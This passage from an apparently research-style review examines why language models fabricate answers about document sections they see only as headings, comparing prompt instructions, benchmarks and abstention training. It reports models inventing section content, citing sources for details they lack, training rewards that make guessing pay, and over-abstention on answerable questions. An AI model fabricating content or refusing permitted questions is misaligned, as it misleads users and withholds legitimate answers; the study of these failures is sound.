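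This suggests the hypothesis that the familiar words in a heading such as "Boolean encoding" might suppress the default refusal even though the section's text is missing. In Nguyen and colleagues' terms, the heading would add to the early push towards answering, and the later push towards abstention would be too weak to reverse it.

The simplest form of this hypothesis, that familiar words alone are enough to prompt an answer, has a problem. The question "How does E.L.I.A. encode boolean values?" contains the familiar words whether or not the heading is visible, so the models should also have answered when given the scoped table. They abstained on nearly every question, so a full table must add something more. It might confirm that the document covers the topic, which the model could treat as equivalent to having read the section. It might also work through repetition, since a thousand headings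 contain many familiar terms.

### Chudinov's explanation

On HackerNoon, Chudinov offers his own explanation of fabrication, which he says goes beyond what his experiment tested. He compares fabrication to a cipher with two keys. One is the table of contents, which supplies the structure and terminology, and the other is the model's training, which supplies general knowledge of the field. Each heading selects a piece of that knowledge, which the model then presents as the document's content. He claims that fabrication fails if either key is missing.

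The boolean answer fits this account well, and the scoped-table result supports the claim about the first key. Chudinov did not test the claim about the second key. Three of his five fabrication patterns (restated headings, listed subheadings and extended codes) also need little outside knowledge.

His description of the mechanism is weaker. He writes that a transformer, the usual design of a language model, searches for a whole text that satisfies every constraint at once. In ordinary use, a model computes probabilities for the next token, picks a token and repeats, without comparing complete answers. The two-key idea does not depend on his description, because headings can still influence each step.

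Chudinov's two-key account mainly explains what a model writes once it answers, while the known-entity hypothesis concerns whether it answers at all, so both could be true. The two-key account shares a weakness with the hypothesis, because the question alone could select the same general knowledge. It still has to explain why seeing the heading leads the model to answer instead of abstaining. Chudinov suggests this is partly because current training rewards confident, detailed answers full of citations, which is close to the incentive argument.

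### What each explanation predicts

The predictions below follow from the explanations, and nobody has yet tested them against one another.

| Explanation | Instructions to abstain | Training to abstain | Removing headings without text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rewards guesses | Should help if they state the cost of an unsupported answer | Should help if abstaining earns more than an unsupported answer | Should help only if headings make a guess seem more likely to be right |
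| Familiar headings suppress refusal | Should help in part, but less when headings are very familiar | Should work best on examples with familiar headings and no text | Should help, and bare section numbers should work as well |
| Headings select general knowledge | Should do little, according to Chudinov | Could teach refusal, though the general knowledge remains | Should help greatly, and vaguer headings should also reduce fabrication |

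All three explanations are consistent with the scoped table's success, so that result does not favour any of them. A better test would keep the question and the loaded text fixed and change only the missing section's heading. The heading could be "Boolean encoding", "General provisions", an invented word or just "2.1.10.6". If familiarity is the trigger, "General provisions" should prompt answers about as often as "Boolean encoding". If headings work by selecting knowledge, "Boolean encoding" should produce far more fabricated detail.

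Another version could keep the informative heading and add the label "text not supplied". The familiar words and selected topic would stay the same, but the heading would no longer suggest that the model has the section. If the model again abstained as often as it did with the scoped table, developers could keep the full outline for navigation and mark the missing sections.

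## Prompt experiments on instructions to abstain

Labelling a section "text not supplied" is one of several instructions a developer can put in a prompt. Instructions are easy to try because neither the model nor the retrieval system has to change. Apart from Chudinov's results, the evidence in this section is indirect, because researchers have tested these instructions with missing, flawed or irrelevant text but not with headings whose text is absent.

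### Five kinds of instruction

| Instruction | Typical wording | Weak point when headings are visible |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | "Answer only from the supplied text" | A heading is also supplied text |
| Abstain if silent | "If the text does not contain the answer, say so" | The model has to notice that the text is missing |
| Quote first | "Copy the sentence that answers the question, then answer" | The model may copy a heading |
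| Confidence threshold | "Answer only if you are more than 75% confident" | A model can be confident about a section it has not read |
| Inventory | "You have the text of sections 3.1 and 3.2 only" | The software must update the list after every search |

An instruction to abstain gives the model something to do when the loaded text doesn't contain the answer, which the text-only rule does not. The confidence threshold, which comes from the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, suits questions answered from memory better than questions about a document, because a likely guess passes it even without support from the loaded text. An inventory lists the sections whose text is loaded, so the model doesn't have to work this out by comparing a thousand headings with the text in front of it.

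### A sample prompt

This untested example prompt is for an assistant that sees a manual's full table of contents and the text of a few sections. It combines every instruction in the table except the confidence threshold.

1. "You have the text of sections 3.1 and 3.2 and the first half of section 5.4. You do not have the text of any other section." The retrieval software fills in the numbers for each question. It has to mention the half section, because a section that a tool has cut off can look complete.
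2. "A heading tells you that a section exists. It does not tell you what the section says." This line rules out restating a heading, expanding it from general knowledge, or listing subheadings as the answer.
3. "Before you answer, copy the sentence from the section text that supports your answer. A heading does not count." The model has to find support before it commits to an answer, and software can check that the copied sentence really occurs in the body text.
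4. "If no sentence supports an answer, reply: 'The supplied text does not answer this question.' You may add the number and title of a section that looks relevant, but nothing about its content." The fixed wording makes abstentions easy to count. Naming the section lets the user look it up, so the outline remains useful for navigation.
5. "If the text answers part of the question, answer that part and say what is missing." Without this line, a cautious model may refuse the whole question.

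### An instruction and a gate, separately and together

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, compared the same models with and without an instruction to abstain. The test had 50 questions, ten for each of five situations:

- The text contains the answer.
- There is no text, or the text lacks the answer.
- Two sources contradict each other.
- The text is on the right topic but lacks the answer.
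- The question is unanswerable, and the prompt demands a confident answer.

A model should answer in the first situation and abstain in the other four, so the ideal abstention rate is 80%. Three OpenAI models each answered the questions under four conditions: a baseline without an abstention instruction, the instruction alone, a "hard gate" alone, and both together.

The gate is a program that blocks answers with too little support. It computes a support deficit, S, from three numbers between 0 and 1:

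S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

The program generates three responses, and A is the share that agree with the majority. P is the overlap in wording between the responses to the original question and to a rephrased version. C is the share of the response's content words that also occur in the supplied text, or zero if there is no text. The gate blocks the answer if S is above 0.55, which means that A, P and C average less than 0.45.

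| Model | Condition | Accuracy | Fabrication | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Baseline | 62% | 38% | 42% |
| | Instruction | 98% | 0% | 82% |
| | Gate | 80% | 20% | 60% |
| | Both | 98% | 0% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | Baseline | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| | Instruction | 98% | 0% | 82% |
| | Gate | 82% | 18% | 62% |
| | Both | 98% | 0% | 82% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Baseline | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| | Instruction | 94% | 6% | 76% |
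| | Gate | 76% | 24% | 56% |
| | Both | 96% | 4% | 78% |

Accuracy here includes correct abstentions. The instruction accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Adding the gate raised the total by one question out of 150, a case of contradictory sources that GPT-3.5-turbo had missed. The instruction alone brought two of the three models to zero fabrication, although Hintsanen concludes that both mechanisms are needed to get near zero. The instruction also led GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to each abstain on one of ten answerable questions.

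Of the five situations, text that is on topic but lacks the answer most resembles a heading without text. GPT-4o-mini fabricated answers to three of the ten questions of this kind at baseline, two with the gate and none with the instruction. Ten questions are too few to show that the instruction solves the problem, because a model with a true failure rate as high as 31% could still get through all ten without fabricating an answer.

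The gate did worst on contradictory sources, where GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still fabricated 70% of the time. They consistently repeated the answer from one source, so the gate did not flag it. Fabrications based on headings could pass in the same way. If a model gave the bytes 0x00 and 0x01 for E.L.I.A.'s boolean values in all three responses, A would be 1. If P were 0.6 and none of the answer's words occurred in the loaded text, C would be 0 and S would be 1 − 1.6/3 = 0.47, so the gate would let the fabrication through. If the software also counted headings as supplied text, C would rise and S would fall, making the fabrication look even better supported.

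Hintsanen also asked 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, without supplying any text. With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained on all 100. GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on 62, and adding the gate raised this to 100. The baseline abstention rate was zero for every model, but this means little because only replies that began with the word "abstain" counted, and the baseline models were not told to use it.

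All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and Hintsanen tried only one wording of the instruction. The combined system needs 22 model calls per question, which is a lot of computation for one extra correct result in 150.

### A larger test, and the effect of reasoning training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also compared models with and without an instruction, on a much larger scale. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including questions with false premises and questions whose context lacks a necessary detail. A system prompt describing the situations that call for abstention made models abstain more often when they should, without significantly reducing the share of abstentions that were justified.

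Some of this gain may come from hedging. Kirichenko and colleagues counted a reply as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, added caveats or answered only part of the question. Under that definition, a fabricated answer with a caveat could count as a success. They doubt that a prompt can fix models' poor reasoning about uncertainty, which they see as the underlying problem.

Their results for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, support that doubt. They compared two such models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. The intermediate steps often expressed uncertainty, but the final answer was definite and sometimes relied on context the model had invented. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes a similar gap, in which reasoning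 models internally recognise that a problem is unsolvable but their answers do not show it. The system prompt raised abstention in reasoning models too, so it is still worth using with them.

Longer reasoning does not have a consistent effect. When s1.1 was allowed to reason longer, its accuracy rose while its abstention stayed flat or fell. Muhamed and colleagues found that giving Claude Sonnet 4 up to 4,096 tokens for reasoning changed its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point. Jung and Gonen (2026) found in *PHANTOMBENCH* that the open model GPT-OSS-20B fabricated less on a benchmark of invented terms and names at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one.

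### Passages on the right topic without the answer

A retrieval system that misses the right passage usually returns others on the same subject. Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) reproduced this situation in *LIT-RAGBench* with 54 questions about fictional companies, products and people, so no model could answer them from memory. They removed the passages that held the answers and left related ones that shared keywords with the questions. Six more questions had contradictory or incomplete passages, for a total of 60 on which a model should abstain. They instructed every model to answer from the given text and to say if the evidence was missing.

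The counts below follow from the percentages for the English version.

| Model | Correct abstentions (of 60) | Over-abstentions (of 54) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 56 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50 | 12 |

Most of these models followed the instruction well. GPT-5 made nearly as many correct abstentions as Claude Sonnet 4 and only a quarter as many over-abstentions, so a model can abstain reliably without being extremely cautious. Language also affected the results. Llama 3.1 8B abstained correctly on only 36 of the 60 original Japanese questions. When models did fabricate, they often supplied plausible general knowledge, much as Chudinov's models did under headings.

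The result for Claude Sonnet 4 contrasts with Chudinov's, whose Sonnet abstained on only six of 20 questions when given the full table of contents. If he used the same version, headings may be more likely than related passages to make a model answer when it should abstain. A model can read a related passage and find no answer there, whereas a heading indicates that the answer exists somewhere. But the two experiments also used different documents and questions, and perhaps different instructions, so the comparison only suggests a hypothesis to test.

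Muhamed and colleagues report much lower scores than Itai and colleagues, largely because their *RefusalBench* is a stricter test. They took questions that leading models could answer and had other models alter the question or the passage in one of 176 ways. They then told each tested model either to answer or to refuse with a code for the reason. A refusal counted as correct only if it gave the right one of six reasons, which included missing information, contradiction and a false premise.

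With one document, Claude Sonnet 4 had the best refusal accuracy, 73.0%. With several documents, its accuracy fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 47.4%. Some of these failures were refusals with the wrong reason code. Models used "missing information" as a catch-all, so a model could score zero even when it declined to answer, which would be enough for a document assistant. "Missing information" is also the correct reason when a section's text is absent, and it was one of the easier reasons to identify in the single-document test. The low overall scores therefore probably understate how well an abstention instruction would work for an absent section.

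Neither benchmark tests models without an instruction to abstain, so neither can show how much the instruction contributed. The models are also no longer current. The newest in *LIT-RAGBench* is the August 2025 version of GPT-5.

### The cost in unanswered questions

In the single-document test of Muhamed and colleagues, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of those it should have answered. Models that missed fewer refusals tended to make more unwarranted ones, with a correlation of −0.78.

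Over-abstention varies widely among models given the same instruction, as the counts for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 show. A prompt that works well with one model may therefore be too strict for another, so developers who switch models need to test the prompt again.

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of how many answers can be lost to caution. It asked 25 models for a short overview of randomly chosen subjects and three specific facts about each, without supplying a document. GPT-5-mini abstained on 49.7% of the questions and GPT-5 on 10.1%. GPT-5-mini gave replies that did not match the subject at all on about 4% of all questions, and GPT-5 did so on about 7%. Per hundred questions, GPT-5-mini left about 40 more unanswered and gave three or four fewer mismatched replies. Some of its abstentions were surely justified, because a smaller model knows less, so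 not all 40 are over-abstentions in the sense used here.

Another pair of models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each gave a reply that matched the subject on 38.8% of the questions. Llama abstained on 31.2% and gave mismatched replies on 30.0%, while Gemma abstained on 2.5% and gave mismatched replies on 58.7%. Ideally, an abstention instruction would likewise replace mismatched replies with abstentions and leave the number of matching replies unchanged.

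### Abstentions that still contain fabrications

A reply can decline to answer a question and still include false information. Jung and Gonen examined 64 abstentions from their benchmark, in which models faced questions about things that do not exist. Of these, 23 made specific claims about related subjects, and 11 of the 23 contained something false or nonexistent. Those 11 are 17.2% of all the abstentions, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 28%.

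The models had no document to consult, so the rate may differ for a document assistant, but the risk is similar. A model asked about an absent section could admit that it doesn't have the text and then add that such sections "typically" specify 0x00 and 0x01. An evaluator who counts abstentions would miss the added claim or even reward it. The fourth line of the sample prompt is meant to prevent such additions by limiting the model to the section's number and title.

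The form of the question also affected how often models fabricated. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered as if an invented term were real 2.8% of the time when asked whether the term existed, and 35.0% of the time when asked what it meant. A prompt could use this difference by having the model state whether it has a section's text before describing the section's contents. Nobody has tried this with headings, and a full table of contents might lead the model to say it has the text when it doesn't.

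Requiring citations does not solve the problem either. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) told models to cite sources for factual claims when answering questions about law, medicine and research. They checked whether each cited source existed and supported the claim, and used a different check for coding questions. Even the best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had a fabrication rate of about 30%. Models often cited a suitable source for details it did not contain, just as a model does when it puts invented text under a real section number. The study had no condition without the citation instruction, so it does not show whether asking for citations reduces fabrication. An exact quotation is safer than a bare citation because software can search the loaded text for it, although a real quotation may still fail to support the answer.

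### Chudinov's claim that instructions do not work

Chudinov claims that the instruction "answer only from provided content" does not work, which is too broad if he means instructions in general. An abstention instruction cut fabrication from 30–50% to 0–6% in Hintsanen's test, and a system prompt raised abstention in *AbstentionBench*. Chudinov's instruction also restricts the model to the provided text without specifying what to do if the content is missing. Adding "if the text is silent, say so" might have helped.

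A narrower version of his claim may still be right. Models in the other experiments never saw a detailed outline of text they did not have, and Opus answered every question when it could see such an outline. He never tested his grounding prompt with the full table of contents, so his results can't confirm or rule out the narrower claim.

The missing comparison would use the same document, loaded chapters and full table of contents, with and without an abstention instruction. It should include enough answerable questions to measure over-abstention, and it could test the text-only rule, the instruction to abstain and the inventory separately. Even a test with 20 out-of-scope questions would be informative, because a rise from no abstentions to six by Opus would be unlikely to be chance. If the instruction brought Opus close to the 18 abstentions it made with the scoped table, developers could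 keep the full table of contents and edit the prompt. If abstentions stayed near zero, they would have to change what the model sees or how it is trained.

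## Training experiments on learning to abstain

Training can make a model more willing to abstain, but it can also make it ignore an instruction to abstain. The experiments in this section are indirect evidence, because the researchers trained models on questions with missing or irrelevant information rather than on headings without text.

### Learning from examples and from pairs

In supervised training, a developer collects questions, each with a text, and writes the reply the model should give. The reply is an answer if the text contains one and an abstention if it does not. Training then makes these replies more probable. The data includes no examples of replies to avoid.

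Preference training adds a bad reply to each example. For an out-of-scope question, the preferred reply is an abstention and the rejected one is a fabricated answer. For an answerable question, the preferred reply is the answer and the rejected one can be an abstention. The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), widens the gap between the two replies' probabilities. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Divide-Then-Align*, write the loss for one pair as

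loss = −log σ(τ × (log p(preferred) − log p(rejected)))

Here p is the probability the model assigns to a reply, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and τ sets how strongly the gap counts. The loss shrinks as the gap grows, so a model can lower the loss by making the rejected reply less likely without making the preferred reply more likely. Sun and colleagues saw this happen and added a supervised loss on the preferred replies to correct it.

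### When a reward makes answering pay

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and a grader scores them. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, as in the exam that Kalai and colleagues describe, abstaining never scores better than guessing. If a wrong answer scores −1 instead, an answer with probability p of being correct scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. Abstaining still scores 0, so answering is better on average only when p is above 50%.

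A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several replies to the same question and compares them. Each reply gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative advantage less likely. For example, a group of four replies might contain one correct reply, one abstention and two wrong replies.

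| Reply | Reward (1 or 0) | Advantage | Reward (1, 0 or −1) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.51 |
| Abstention | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |

With the two-value reward, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, and training discourages the abstention as much as the wrong answers. With the three-value reward, the mean is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.83, and training mildly encourages the abstention because it scored above the mean.

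An out-of-scope question has no correct answer if the grader marks replies against the loaded text. If one of four replies abstains and the other three fabricate, the two-value reward gives all four 0 and the model learns nothing. The three-value reward gives the abstention an advantage of +1.73. If all four replies fabricate, they score the same under either reward, and the model again learns nothing. A model that abstains on 1% of its attempts would produce an abstention in only about 4% of groups of four. Claude Opus never abstained in Chudinov's test with the full table of contents, so a developer training a model like that would probably have to start with supervised examples.

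### Trust-Align: refusing when the documents fall short

In *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, Song, Sim and colleagues (2024) built Trust-Align, a set of 19,000 preference pairs. They gathered about 10,000 questions and combined them with supporting and irrelevant documents in about 70,000 ways. To make a question unanswerable, they supplied only documents that resembled the supporting ones but did not contain the answer, and they made a refusal the preferred reply. The rejected replies came from a model they had trained on the same datasets, and included answers to unanswerable questions and refusals of answerable ones.

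The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on two test sets. Questions in QAMPARI have many correct answers, and those in ELI5 call for longer explanations. The over-abstention rates are calculated from the share of answerable questions that each version answered.

| Version | QAMPARI: correct abstentions | QAMPARI: over-abstention | ELI5: correct abstentions | ELI5: over-abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
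| Untrained, default prompt | 35.6% | 13.9% | 17.7% | 6.8% |
| Untrained, refusal prompt | 97.9% | 91.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Supervised training | 87.7% | 47.5% | 83.0% | 51.2% |
| Preference training | 89.1% | 50.2% | 89.7% | 64.7% |

The refusal prompt made the untrained model refuse nearly every question. The trained versions received the same prompt and were much better at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones, but they still refused about half or more of the answerable ones. Some of these refusals may have been reasonable, because a question counted as answerable if the documents supported just one of the expected claims.

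Preference training was no better than supervised training at deciding when to refuse. On ELI5 it raised correct abstentions by about seven percentage points and over-abstention by 14. Its clearer benefit was better citations for nearly every model. Answer correctness, scored out of 100, rose on QAMPARI from 5.8 for the untrained model with the default prompt to 35.4 after preference training, but fell on ELI5 from 23.7 to 20.8.

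When the researchers removed all unanswerable questions from the training data, the model answered every question in a third test set, ASQA. With those questions included, it answered 56%, fairly close to the 64% that were answerable. Supervised training also improved GPT-4o, so the approach is not limited to small open models. On questions from a dataset not used in training, GPT-4o answered 66% before the training and 37% after, and its combined score for answering and refusing correctly rose from 64.4 to 71.7.

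### Divide-Then-Align: what the model knows and what the text contains

Sun and colleagues started from models that other researchers had trained to answer despite irrelevant passages. Two of the three never abstained in the tests, and adding examples to the prompt did not change that. Developers who fine-tune a model to ignore bad search results therefore risk removing its ability to abstain when no result is good.

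*Divide-Then-Align* sorts questions into four groups by whether the model can answer from memory and whether the retrieved passages contain the answer.

| Model knows the answer | Passages contain it | Preferred reply |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Answer |
| Yes | No | Answer |
| No | Yes | Answer |
| No | No | "I don't know" |

The researchers built 10,000 preference pairs from these groups and tested three Llama models on 3,000 questions. With Llama 2 7B, correct abstentions rose from 0% to 65.0%, but the share of answerable questions that the model answered correctly fell from 70.2% to 63.7%. Over-abstention, inferred from the published figures, was about 21% for this model and between 12% and 21% across the three.

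Much of this selectivity came from the rejected replies. Without the preference loss, the 7B model abstained correctly more often (78.6%), but its over-abstention rose to about 54%. When the researchers left out the questions that the model could not answer from its own knowledge or the passages, the model never abstained, just as in the Trust-Align experiment.

A document assistant would need a different rule for the second row of the table. If a model knows what a contract clause usually says but the clause is not in the loaded text, presenting that knowledge as the contract's content is a fabrication. Sun and colleagues also tested a version that based its decision to abstain on the passages alone. It abstained on 77.3% of the questions in the last row, but its overall accuracy was 58.9%, compared with 64.1% for the full method. Part of that drop comes from abstentions that would be correct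 in a document assistant, because the scoring counts an abstention as a mistake whenever the model knew the answer. But the version also made less use of passages that did contain the answer, which would be a loss. Its success rate on questions it could answer only from the passages fell from 52.8% to 41.7%.

### TruthRL: changing the price of an abstention

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models with GRPO and the three-value reward, then varied the reward for abstaining. If that reward is *a* and the model's answer has probability *p* of being correct, answering has the higher expected reward when 2*p* − 1 > *a*, or *p* > (1 + *a*)/2. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved text on CRAG, a set of factual questions.

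| Training | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Supervised, answers only | – | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| Abstention scored as wrong | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Abstention earns −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| Abstention earns 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Abstention earns 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

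The results were as expected from the reward values. When abstention scored the same as a wrong answer, the model almost stopped abstaining. Raising the reward for abstention from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 wrong answers and about one correct answer per hundred questions. Raising it again to 0.5 removed only 3.6 more wrong answers, along with six more correct ones. A developer can keep raising the reward to reduce fabrications, but at some point each increase will remove more correct answers than wrong ones.

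These results do not separate justified abstentions from unjustified ones. The version that earned 0 for abstaining gave 3.7 fewer correct answers per hundred than the version that hardly ever abstained, which roughly indicates how many correct answers it lost by abstaining. On a harder subset where almost no method found the right answer, the model abstained on 84.5% of questions and was wrong on the rest.

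Under Wei and colleagues' formula, a group discourages abstention only if correct replies outnumber wrong ones, although they describe any group with at least one correct reply as doing so. The worked group above contains a correct reply, yet the abstention has a positive advantage. This is sensible, because a model that gets only one in three attempted answers right should abstain more often.

Supervised training transferred poorly to a different subject. R-Tuning, one of the comparison methods, teaches a model to say "I don't know" to questions it failed on all 256 attempts. After training on CRAG, that model abstained on 91.3% of school mathematics problems and solved 2.4%. The *TruthRL* model abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%. A developer who trains a model to abstain on document questions should therefore test it on unrelated tasks too.

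The *TruthRL* reward has a weakness when used to train document assistants, because the grader compares an answer with a reference answer and not with the retrieved text. A model can often guess correctly what an unseen section of a conventional manual says, so training on such manuals could encourage it to fabricate content from headings.

### How ordinary reinforcement training removes abstention

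Developers often use reinforcement learning to improve a model's mathematics, rewarding only correct solutions. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how this training affects abstention. They trained four open models on competition problems and then gave them unanswerable questions. Every question included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of the unanswerable word problems in the UMWP dataset before training and 8% after. The other models also abstained less after training, consistent with Kirichenko and colleagues' findings on reasoning training.

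The researchers then replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones and repeated the training. An OpenAI model had made the unanswerable problems from ordinary ones, for example by deleting a necessary number. Abstaining on an unanswerable problem earned 1 point. The table shows abstention rates on UMWP and on SelfAware, a set of unanswerable factual questions.

| Model | UMWP: ordinary training | UMWP: 10% unanswerable | SelfAware: ordinary training | SelfAware: 10% unanswerable |
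|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

With a small share of unanswerable problems in the training data, the three larger models abstained far more often than after ordinary training. The smallest model needed a 30% share before it abstained reliably. Accuracy on answerable problems mostly fell by no more than five percentage points, but by up to ten on one set of 40 competition problems. At a 50% share, accuracy fell further, with Qwen2.5-7B's average dropping from about 55% to 45%.

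Song, Shi and Zhao take the SelfAware result as evidence that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But the answerable test sets all covered mathematics or closely related problems, and a model that refused every factual question would also score 100% on SelfAware. The experiment needed answerable factual questions to rule this out, and the R-Tuning result shows that this is a real risk.

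The training data also contained errors. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the altered problems and found that about 13% were not properly unanswerable. Training on such problems rewards a model for abstaining on questions it could have solved.

### Rewards that punish needless abstention

The reward in *The Hallucination Tax* is 0 both for a wrong answer and for abstaining on an answerable question. Let q be the model's estimated probability that a question is unanswerable, and p its estimated probability of answering correctly if the question is answerable. The average reward is q for abstaining and (1 − q)p for answering, so abstaining gives a higher reward when q > p/(1 + p). If p is 50%, the model should abstain when q is above 33%.

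*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) deducts a point for abstaining on an answerable question. The expected score for abstaining is then q − (1 − q), which is better than the score for answering when q > (1 + p)/(2 + p). If p is 50%, the model has to be more than 60% sure that the question is unanswerable before abstaining scores better. This rule should reduce needless abstentions, but it also allows more fabrications when the model is unsure whether it has the text.

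The same work trains the model to state whether the question is answerable before solving it. Supervised examples first teach this format, and reinforcement learning then rewards the outcome. A document assistant could first state whether the relevant section's text is present, as in the two-step prompt that Jung and Gonen's results suggest.

Several other projects from 2026 change what the model should do when information is missing:

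- *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a 3-billion-parameter model to refuse first and then name the missing information or ask for it. An assistant could use this format to name the section it needs.
- *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) ranks three acceptable replies, with a question to the user first, a conditional answer second and an abstention last. Conditional answers would be risky with headings, because "if E.L.I.A. follows C, it uses 0x00 and 0x01" puts the same invented detail in front of the user.
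- *GRACE* (2026) trains models to answer from supplied evidence or abstain. When it compares them with search agents, it counts a request for another search as an abstention. With an index server, requesting the missing section would be the best response available.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) notes that developers mostly train leading search agents with the two-value reward. Agents that navigate documents by their outlines may therefore have learned to answer even when they have not opened the right section.

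How often a model abstains also varies with why the question is unanswerable. One model compared in *TIAR* (2026) abstained on 95.7% of questions whose answer nobody knows, 60.7% of mathematics problems with missing information and 45.6% of questions with a false premise. Good results on unknowable facts are therefore weak evidence that a model will abstain when asked about a section it cannot see. *TIAR* leaves retrieval-augmented generation to future work.

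Developers can also test released models by leaving out a file or image that the prompt mentions. This resembles showing a model only a table of contents, because in both cases the prompt implies that the model has the content. But comparing released models this way cannot isolate the effect of training, since they usually differ in size, data and many other respects. That requires comparing the same model before and after a known change in its training.

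### Training on headings without text

Chudinov proposes on HackerNoon that developers include "scope-boundary training pairs" in their data. The model would see headings for topics X, Y and Z but text only for X, and would learn to refuse questions about Y and Z. He has not tested the idea, but it is plausible because models in the experiments above abstained far more once their training included unanswerable questions. Those experiments also suggest that the data needs answerable examples to keep the model from refusing too much, which he does not specify.

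A developer could build the data from public documents with numbered sections, such as internet standards, statutes and software manuals:

1. Split a document into headings and section texts, and load the text of a few sections.
2. Write questions that a single section answers, and check that no other section answers them. Specifications often repeat a rule or refer to it elsewhere, so a heading alone does not show where the answers are.
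3. Use each question twice with the same full table of contents, once with its section loaded and once without. The correct reply is an answer in the first case and an abstention in the second.
4. For preference training, let the untrained model answer the out-of-scope version and use its fabrication as the rejected reply. For the answerable version, use an abstention as the rejected reply.
5. Add examples with a scoped table, with no table, and with a section cut off before the relevant sentence.

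The third step provides the answerable controls. If every example with a full table of contents ended in a refusal, the model could learn to refuse whenever it saw a long list of headings. If all questions about encoding were out of scope, it could learn to refuse questions about encoding. When the question and headings are the same in both versions, the model can determine which reply is right only from the loaded text.

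A drawback of public documents, compared with the private E.L.I.A. specification, is that a model may have memorised them. It might correctly answer a question about an absent section of a well-known standard from memory. The training target should still be an abstention, unlike in *Divide-Then-Align*. Developers could also change some names and values in the documents so that an answer from memory would differ from the answer in the text.

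Such an experiment takes a moderate amount of computing. Song, Shi and Zhao report about 150 hours on A100 graphics processors to train a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, not counting data preparation. Companies that use a model only through an online service would need its provider to offer fine-tuning or do the training.

### A test on documents the model has not seen

A fair test would use documents not used in training, including types missing from the training data. If the model was trained on internet standards, the test could use contracts and medical guidelines. Some documents should be private or newer than the model's training data, so that the model cannot answer from memory. The questions should again come in pairs, with the relevant section loaded in one version and absent in the other.

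The experiment should compare at least three versions of the same model:

| Version | Training data | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None added | The starting rates |
| General abstention | Missing text, no headings | Whether training like Trust-Align is already enough |
| Heading abstention | Missing text with headings visible | Whether headings need examples of their own |

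Each version should be tested on the questions with both a full table of contents and a scoped one. If the general version abstained well with the scoped table but not with the full one, ordinary abstention training would not prevent fabrication prompted by headings. If the heading version then abstained equally well with both tables, its CRR would be close to 100%, and Chudinov's proposal would have worked as long as the model still answered the answerable questions.

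With 200 out-of-scope questions, the margin of error on an abstention rate is at most about seven percentage points. The questions should come from at least 20 documents, because questions about the same document tend to succeed or fail together.

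## Experiments on removing, scoping and filtering what the model sees

Developers who cannot retrain a model can still change its input. Chudinov tested two such changes, a scoped table of contents and an index server, and saw less fabrication with both. The other evidence in this section is indirect, because it comes from tests that used deleted lines, irrelevant passages or long documents and did not vary the headings.

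### One manual, four designs

Take an invented manual for a cold-storage unit, with five sections:

1. Installation
2. Temperature alarms
3. Defrost cycle
4. Backup battery
5. Warranty

A user asks how long the backup battery lasts. The search component returns section 2 and the first half of section 3, but not section 4. A model that sees all five headings might reply "24 hours (section 4)". Each of the four designs below is meant to prevent that reply.

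| Design | What the model sees | What it should prevent | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoped table of contents | Headings 2 and 3, with the loaded text | An answer built on heading 4 | Section 2 mentions "section 4, Backup battery" |
| Outline built from retrieved chunks | Headings taken from the chunks themselves | An answer built on heading 4 | One of the chunks is the manual's contents page |
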